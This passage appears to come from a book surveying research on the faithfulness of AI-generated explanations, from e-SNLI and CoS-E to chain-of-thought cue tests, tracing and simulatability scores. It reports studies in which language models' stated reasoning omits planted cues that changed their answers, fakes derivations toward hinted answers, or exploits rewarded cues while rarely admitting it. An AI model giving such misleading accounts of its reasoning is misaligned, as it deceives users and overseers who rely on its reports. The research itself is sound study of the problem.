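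Their training data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with five sentences describing each photograph. Nobody had written these sentences as explanations, and many of them, such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", fit several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained the text generator to maximise a sum of two terms:

log p(human sentence | photograph, species) + λ × (expected probability that a classifier names the right species from the generated sentence alone).

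The first term keeps the text close to what people wrote about the photograph, and the second favours features that set the species apart. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, but five equally good versions would each have averaged 3, so its advantage was small.

The generator takes the predicted species as an input, so a wrong prediction can distort the text. When Hendricks and colleagues paired a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", the generated sentence mentioned colours that were not in the photograph.

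Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, also generated explanations for a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 pairs of moves and remarks. From these they wrote a grammar that produces a suitable remark for any situation in the game, and they trained a translation network to turn situations and moves into such remarks. The network's remarks matched the right grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map. Then 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. They were more satisfied with the robot that gave reasons than with the one that announced its moves or the one that displayed numbers.

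Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the remarks need not reflect how the program chose its moves. The program and the translation network learned separately, and the network learned only how people talk about the game. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied the information the network received about the game to produce different styles of explanation.

### e-SNLI and other collections of human explanations

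*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations on a much larger scale. It built on SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The human explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

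The 6,325 crowd workers were given pairs of sentences with their correct labels. For each pair, they highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation using some of them. They rewrote the 11% of explanations that only fitted the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers still judged almost 10% of a sample of 1,000 explanations to be wrong.

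Correct explanations are harder to produce by shortcut than correct labels. Some words in a hypothesis help predict the label ("sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions), so a network given only the hypothesis, without the premise, got 66 of 100 labels right. A similar network given the same input wrote correct explanations in only about 7 of 100 cases.

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations. The table lists a few that contain free text.

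| Dataset | Task | Explained examples | Source of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | about 569,000 | Crowd workers |
| VQA-X | Questions about images | 28,180 | Crowd workers |
| BDD-X | Control of self-driving cars | about 26,000 | Crowd workers |
| LIAR-PLUS | Checking political and other claims | 12,836 | Conclusions of published fact-checks |
| CoS-E (version 1.11) | Common-sense questions | 10,962 | Crowd workers |

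The quality of the explanations varies a great deal. In CoS-E, the incorrect explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears with 529 different questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single worker wrote it each time.

### What each order of steps allows

A system can predict first, explain first, or learn to do both in one network. The order determines whether the explanation could have influenced the prediction.

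| Arrangement | Steps | Can the text affect the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | One model makes the prediction, and another writes text from the case and the prediction | No |
| Explain, then predict | One model writes text from the case, and another makes the prediction from the text alone | Yes, it is all the second model sees |
| Joint | One network makes the prediction and then writes the text, using shared internal features | Not in the case at hand, but learning to explain can change how the network predicts |

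Dana's justification belongs to the first row. The bank could delete the language model and every applicant would still get the same decision.

If the bank explained first, one model would write a sentence about Dana's application, and another would read only that sentence and decide on the loan. The sentence would then be a cause of her refusal, but she would still not know why the first model wrote it, and its wording might reveal a decision that this model had in effect already made. In e-SNLI, a network that read only the human explanation recovered the correct label 96.8% of the time. People often write "X implies Y" for entailment and "one cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction, so a model has to settle on a label before it can choose the right phrase. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) likewise object in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that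 a model that explains first must implicitly predict the label.

They also show that the explanation often contains too little information to predict the answer. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The predicting model must choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. On the version of CoS-E with five answer choices, a model given the human explanation was right 68.6% of the time, and one also given the question was right 80.8% of the time. However, a model that sees the question can answer without using the explanation, so its prediction is no longer guaranteed to depend on the explanation.

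A joint network learns both tasks from one objective. Camburu and colleagues minimised

α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss),

where each loss is high if the network assigns a low probability to the correct label or to the words of the human explanation. They set α to 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data. Both outputs depend on the same internal features, so they can have a common cause. But as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, a large network could learn both tasks well without using shared information for them.

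Camburu and colleagues hand-graded each system's explanations for the first 100 test examples. For the joint network, they counted only the 80 examples where it predicted the right label.

| System | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention to individual words | 81.7% | 64.3% |

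Explaining first seems to reduce accuracy slightly and produce much better explanations. But the joint network was selected for its label accuracy and the other two for their explanations, so the order of steps may not be the reason for these differences. With a newer language model, T5, Wiegreffe and colleagues found the opposite. On CoS-E questions with three answer choices, a classifier could identify the correct answer from 62.0% of the joint model's explanations and from 53.5% of those written by a model that explained first.

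### Good reasons for an answer reached another way

All these systems learn to explain by imitating people. For a case x with prediction y, and a human explanation e, training a text generator means minimising

−log p(e | x, y).

This quantity does not depend on how the model arrived at y. Suppose the bank asks its loan officers to write reasons for 10,000 past refusals and trains a text generator on them. If officers often mention a short time in the job, the generator will learn to mention it too, and Dana's letter will mention her eight months in the job even though they added only 2 points to her estimated risk. If the bank then replaces its trees with a model that relies on postcodes but refuses the same people, the generator will still write the same letters, because its training examples have not changed.

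Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, showed that such imitation can be convincing. They trained T5 to write a label followed by a reason, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. Five raters judged by majority vote whether each of 100 explanations supported its label. On e-SNLI, the raters approved 90% of the model's explanations but only 78% of the human ones. On CoS-E, they approved 30% and 16%, partly because many of the human explanations were nonsense. The model's explanations were about as good when it was trained on all the CoS-E answers but only 100 of the explanations. Narang and colleagues warn that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

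Human explanations may not record how a person reached the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that researchers often ask people to explain labels chosen by someone else, as in e-SNLI. If the writer is unsure about the label, the explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person. That would not help with tasks that people struggle to explain even after intensive training, such as their example of predicting whether someone will reoffend. Predicting loan repayment may be equally hard to explain, in which case the officers' letters would be a poor guide even to the officers' own decisions.

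### What similarity to a human explanation measures

Researchers often score generated explanations by their similarity to a human-written reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 100, counts the word sequences that two texts share. The joint network of Camburu and colleagues scored 22.4 on e-SNLI, and one person's explanations scored 22.5 against two other people's. By this measure, the network did as well as a person, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. On CoS-E, explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves scored 0.5, while their model's scored 5.2. Two good explanations of the same answer can have few words in common, so BLEU is a poor measure even of plausibility.

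A better similarity measure or a panel of human judges could assess plausibility more accurately, but neither would assess faithfulness. The reference explanation describes why a person would give the label. If the bank's postcode model produced "Your debts are too high for your income", that sentence might match a loan officer's reference perfectly, while the faithful explanation, "People in your postcode often default", would get a low score.

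### Explanations that contradict each other

A reader can sometimes find evidence of a problem by comparing explanations from the same system. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, automated this search for the e-SNLI system that explains first and uses attention. Given the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", the system correctly concluded that he is outside in the snow, and it explained that "Snowboarding is done outside." The search then worked as follows:

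1. A program turned the explanation into statements that contradict it, by removing "not" or by swapping the template of one label for that of another.
2. A second network, trained to run the explanation process in reverse, proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the system to produce one of those statements.
3. The program gave the system the original premise with the new hypothesis and checked whether its explanation exactly matched one of the contradictory statements.

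For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", the system answered "contradiction" and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside." Starting from 9,824 test examples, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. After checking 100 by hand, the researchers estimated that 443 of the distinct pairs came from realistic inputs, a success rate of only about 4.5%. But the search missed any contradiction phrased differently from the program's own list. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so users may never notice the problem.

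According to Camburu and colleagues, a contradiction between explanations shows only that either at least one explanation is unfaithful or the system made at least one of the decisions in a faulty way. Suppose the bank tells Dana that eight months in a job is too short, and tells a successful applicant that eight months shows stability. Someone who saw both letters would know that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the letters or in the decisions. In the snowboarding case, the false statement did affect the answer, because it was the only input to the network that chose the label.

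### Language models that answer and explain

Today's language models can explain their answers without a special dataset of explanations. If the bank let a language model decide on loans, it could ask the model for its reasons. Such a self-explanation comes from the system that made the decision, but it still matters whether the model decides or explains first.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps t before its answer y. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies language models to mobile networks, writes this as

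p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t).

The model produces the answer with its own reasoning in front of it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. If the bank instead asks for a justification e once the model has answered, the formula becomes

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y),

and the justification cannot have influenced an answer that already existed. This is the predict-then-explain arrangement within a single system.

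Having the model write its reasoning before its answer still gives less assurance that the prediction depends on the explanation than having the predictor read only the explanation, because the language model also sees the case and can ignore its own reasoning. *CRAFT* keeps reasoning only if the correct label can be recovered from it and the input together, but the input alone may be enough. A common way to improve accuracy is to have the model write several chains of reasoning for the same case and take the most frequent answer. If three chains for Dana's loan application end in refusal and two in approval, no single chain explains the result.

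In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found that reasoning placed before an answer can strongly affect that answer. They took one model's reasoning on medical calculations, removed any explicit statement of the answer and gave it to other models in place of their own. Agreement between models rose from 25% to 66%, and some of the answers they now agreed on were wrong.

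A model's answer may be determined before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict five small language models' answers to yes-or-no questions from their internal activity just before they began to reason. On questions about whether a social interaction was acceptable, the predictions were almost perfect (an AUC above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing). On logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. When the researchers altered the internal activity to push a model towards the opposite answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player".

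Larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two of them often settled on their answers to simple recall questions early and kept writing, but showed signs of genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, observed that a model often commits to its answer in a single step, after which further reasoning does not change it. So even a text that influenced the answer may contain long passages that did not. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that reasoning written before an answer had no clear advantage over justifications written afterward for predicting a model's answers to related questions.

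### What users see of the reasoning

Most users of the leading commercial models never see the full reasoning. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think before they answer, and they can produce a long internal chain of thought, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Developers can request a summary of it, according to OpenAI reference documentation quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

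Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and newer models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for the summary. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the full text prevents misuse. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

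If the bank used such a model to decide on loans, there could be three texts about its refusal of Dana's loan: the hidden reasoning, another model's summary of that reasoning, and the reasons given in the reply. Only the hidden reasoning could have influenced the decision. The bank could keep the summary on file but could not check it against the original. It also could not reliably get the original by asking the model, because several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse to reveal their internal reasoning in a reply.

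## Whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour

Suppose the bank replaces its 400 trees with a language model that reads each application, decides on it and gives a reason. The model that refused Dana now also writes her letter: "We declined your application because your debt-to-income ratio of 43% is too high." The reason could still be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model generates a self-explanation the same way it generates its prediction, without any separate information about how that process worked.

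Many researchers still rely on a model's written reasoning. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. In medicine, the figure was 14 of 35 papers.

A model's true reasons are usually unknown, so its stated reasons can't be compared with them directly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the usual alternative, which is to change the model's input and judge the explanation by what happens to the prediction. Researchers have developed several tests based on this idea, but the tests detect different faults, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

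### Planting a cue

The bank could take an application that its model approves and add the line "A senior loan officer thinks this should be refused." If the model then refuses the application, the note changed the decision, and an explanation that mentions only the applicant's debts is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in the models' explanations, which supported the chosen option even when it was wrong.

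*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on models that reason before they answer. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the same study also found that models rewarded during training for exploiting a cue used it more, but mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

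Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and again with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five cues made of added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning had relied on the cue. As a check, Young also ran a keyword search and had a panel of three other models judge the texts in which the search found nothing.

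| Cue | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the file give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
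| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most when the cue is the professor's opinion. A keyword search counts any text that mentions the opinion, even if the text then argues for the option on other grounds. It is debatable whether such texts acknowledge the cue, and the result changes by more than 40 percentage points depending on whether they are counted.

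Scores also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A single percentage from a cue test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the cues were worded and which judge was used.

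The final answer a user sees may be less complete than the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. The effect on Dana is the same in either case, because the bank would send her the final answer.

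A cue test can show that an explanation omits a particular influence, because the tester planted that influence. It can't detect influences the tester didn't plant, and it is uninformative when the model ignores the cue. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that an explanation is accurate because, as Barez and colleagues note, the explanation may mention the cue and still misstate everything else.

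### When an omission is a falsehood

Researchers also disagree about what failing shows. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. By that standard, a letter that omits the officer's note is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this standard confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A model computes many things in parallel, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. The debt ratio may have mattered as the letter states, even if the note also mattered.

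Researchers first reproduced the earlier poor results in three small models, where at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention a cue that had changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model and cue.

Their second experiment sampled many chains of reasoning for the same question and measured the probability that at least one of k chains mentioned the cue. With the professor's opinion as the cue, this probability approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because if each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is already 81%. They reply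 that the probability hardly rose in the small models with the other two cues, file tags and black squares marking an option, so the measure separates cues that a model sometimes mentions from cues it almost never mentions. But the bank sends Dana only one letter, so how often a single explanation mentions the cue matters more to her.

The third experiment measured whether a cue can act through reasoning that doesn't mention it. Let x be an application without the officer's note and x′ the same application with it. Let c and c′ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and p the probability of refusal. The experimenter can mix the two:

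direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the probability of refusal is 30% with neither change. Adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 45%, so the direct effect is 15 points. Leaving the note out but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the note present raises it from 30% to 55%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. That reasoning might emphasise the applicant's debts and leave out a good income, without mentioning the officer.

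When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. When file tags revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. So reasoning that omits a cue can still affect the answer, but these results are weak evidence that reasoning discloses what influenced it. An applicant could not learn about the note by reading the text about her debts, even though the note had shaped every sentence.

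The model used to detect whether a text mentioned the cue was also unreliable. Measured against human labels, it detected only 31% of the real mentions, and 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first experiment using only texts that contained none of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

### Editing the input

Some tests add artificial cues to the input, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. A test can also insert an ordinary word and check whether the explanation reflects it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automated this check for models trained on human explanations, including those in e-SNLI.

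In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changed the answer to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person" and did not mention the colour.

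Their program tried several words at several positions, some random and some proposed by a network trained to do so. The ranges below cover four ways to set up prediction and explanation, such as using one joint network or separate networks. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Dataset | Cases where an inserted word changed the prediction | Share of these where the explanation omitted the word | Share of all cases |
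|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

None of the four arrangements was consistently more faithful than the others. This suggests that having a system explain before it predicts is not enough to make it more faithful.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by building a new input from the stated reason. One model had labelled a pair of sentences "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." They gave it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis. It then answered that the second sentence followed from the first, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. The test found this problem in 23% to 40% of the explanations on ComVE, but only 8% to 10% on e-SNLI, where the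 program could build a new input in fewer than half of the cases.

The edit test checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so one that mentioned the blue suit in an irrelevant remark would pass. An inserted word may also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the sentence, and then the explanation might be right to omit it. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such cases to be rare. The number of failures also depends on how thoroughly the program searches for edits. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 edits per input, written by a GPT model to keep the sentences coherent, so its failure rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

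### A sum traced inside a model

For a few simple tasks, researchers can compare a model's explanation with its computation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model contribute to one another and to the output. As Barez and colleagues describe the result, the model combined features that calculate with others that work like a lookup table, for example one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

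One would expect this explanation from a system that learned to explain by imitating people, since people who write about addition describe carrying. It wasn't an attempt to hide anything embarrassing, and the prompt contained no cue or trick question.

In a second case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to reach 4 by calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A cue test would have detected this if the text didn't mention the hint, but it could not have shown where the 0.8 came from.

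Tracing gives the most direct evidence of these methods, but Barez and colleagues warn that detailed tracing scales poorly, while less demanding methods of inspecting a model give only coarse or correlational results. A bank, for this reason, could not trace every refusal. The two cases show that a fluent account of a method can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Predicting the model's other answers

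Cue and edit tests check for failures. Another approach measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to changed questions.

Chen and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. Their score is the share of a model's answers to related questions that a person or another model predicts correctly after reading its explanation. The score depends heavily on which questions are chosen. In one of their examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Nobody can predict the model's answer without knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which was irrelevant to the original question.

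One model has to predict another model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore instructs the predicting model not to assume that the other model will answer correctly, even if the question looks easy.

A high score may mean only that the model was easy to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

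NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

Suppose a bank clerk predicts 80% of the model's decisions correctly from the original application and decision alone, and 86% after also reading the explanation. The NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the clerk's errors. A rise from 50% to 65% would also give 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made the predictions perfect, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

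Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about driving. In most of them, a model read a short description of a person, gave a yes-or-no prediction and explained it. A follow-up question then described another real record, which differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided odd combinations, such as those that random word insertions can produce. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, for a total of 7,000. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers to the follow-up questions.

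The explanations of all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows the lowest and highest results and three of the larger commercial models.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
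| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models gave the worst explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend, and more reasoning before the answer helped little or not at all. The subject mattered more, with NSG averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions considerably worse (−30.4%).

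Some errors were unavoidable because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question. For Qwen 3 32B, this predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while the real explanations reached 35.6%. Randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

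Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make a wrong prediction when given it. Across the ten models they list, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. The two smallest models had the highest rates, and the larger commercial models had rates of about 6% to 8%. The definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

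In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 gave a clearly misleading explanation of its choice. A car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill four women. The stated principle still required the car to continue straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same dilemma.

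Both answers are consistent with sparing women, but only one is consistent with the stated principle. However, each answer came from a single run, and Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against treating single runs as definitive evidence. Repeating both versions many times would show whether the choice reversed because of gender or by chance.

The other datasets don't support the idea that models give misleading explanations mainly to cover up bias, though the example might suggest it. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but they were more common when the two differed in education, which is an acceptable reason for predicting a higher income. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty describing how they used the relevant facts. This eases the concern about covering up bias, but it doesn't help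 a lender much, because the explanation of how education affected the prediction is still wrong.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

A sensible explanation from any source might improve predictions. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family.

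| Family of the model predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers better than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models disagreed on a follow-up case about someone with more education who had been there longer. All five predictors correctly anticipated the model's answer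 after reading its own explanation, but not after reading the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is real but small, since in each family another model's explanation gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The models may rely on similar facts, so that one model's explanation describes another fairly well. Much of the benefit may also come from drawing the predictor's attention to the facts that usually matter, whichever model is being predicted.

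### What people gain

Those predictors were all language models. Hong and Roth ran a similar experiment with both models and people as predictors, using yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. They created seven sets of follow-up questions. Three language models wrote one set each, and the other four came from controlled changes, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds", swapping a key term for a related one or adding a relevant fact.

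Reasoning written before the answer improved predictions no more than justifications written afterwards. For the weaker of two predicting models, accuracy rose by 30.2 points with the reasoning and 31.5 with the justifications. For the stronger one, it rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points respectively. Mayne and colleagues found that for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation shown to users was consistently more useful than the raw reasoning. It was also shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722.

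Explanations helped people far less. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, on follow-ups with an added fact, and fell by 2 percentage points on those written by GPT-3.5.

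The volunteers' notes help explain this. Volunteers did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that didn't settle the matter. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would judge police officers dangerous. Some volunteers abandoned a correct first guess because of such details.

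The experiment had too few participants to establish whether the true gain in accuracy is zero or several points. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it was out of proportion to any gain in accuracy. Hong and Roth also found that the predicting model agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Large gains for predicting models are therefore not evidence that bank clerks would benefit much.

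### Giving one model's reasoning to another

An explanation that contains real reasons might lead a different reader to the same conclusion. Pal and colleagues found this when they gave models another model's reasoning on medical calculations, but the models also picked up the faults in that reasoning. Text from the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lowered the average accuracy of the five models from 32% to 23%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43% with its own reasoning to 24% with the small model's.

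Models can also agree more often without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained another small model further on the medical questions. After this training, other models given its reasoning agreed with one another 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy did not improve.

In a survey, 15 researchers in computing or healthcare rated how clear and easy to understand the reasoning was, and they tended to prefer the versions that produced more agreement. The survey covered only four versions, and it measured plausibility because no one had to use the reasoning for a task.

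Transfer is good evidence that a text communicates a line of argument, but it doesn't test whether the first model followed that argument. If the bank's model refused Dana because of the officer's note and then wrote a strong case against her based on her debts, other models that read the case would probably refuse her too, even though that argument might have played no part in the original decision.

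### Can a false reason predict well?

Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This requirement is reasonable, but using NSG to measure faithfulness also assumes that any explanation that helps with prediction is faithful, which is not always true.

The traced sum is the simplest counterexample. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds digit by digit will still correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right, so Chen and colleagues' score would be high. NSG would show no gain from the false explanation, but only because a predictor who can add doesn't need an explanation.

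A false reason can also have a high NSG. Suppose the bank's language model refuses people because of their postcode but writes "your income is too low" in its letter. Income and postcode are usually correlated, so the false reason still helps to predict decisions. Among 100 similar applicants, a clerk who believes the letter predicts 90 decisions correctly, and a clerk without it predicts 80. The NSG is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, higher than for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested. Real records make this problem worse in one respect, because they preserve the correlation.

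Part of the measured gain may come from a bias in the predicting models, which tend to assume that a slight difference between two questions must matter. When the answer had in fact stayed the same, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting the bias. But a standard sentence saying that small differences rarely change the answer might also have corrected some of it, without explaining any decision. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

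The best evidence that a model's explanations reflect its actual reasons is that they improve predictions of its behaviour more than explanations by other models do. Generic help can't account for this advantage, so the explanations must contain information specific to the model. That information could, however, concern how the model tends to answer rather than why. Hong and Roth found that explanations improved prediction, but they caution that such explanations can still be persuasive stories written after the fact.

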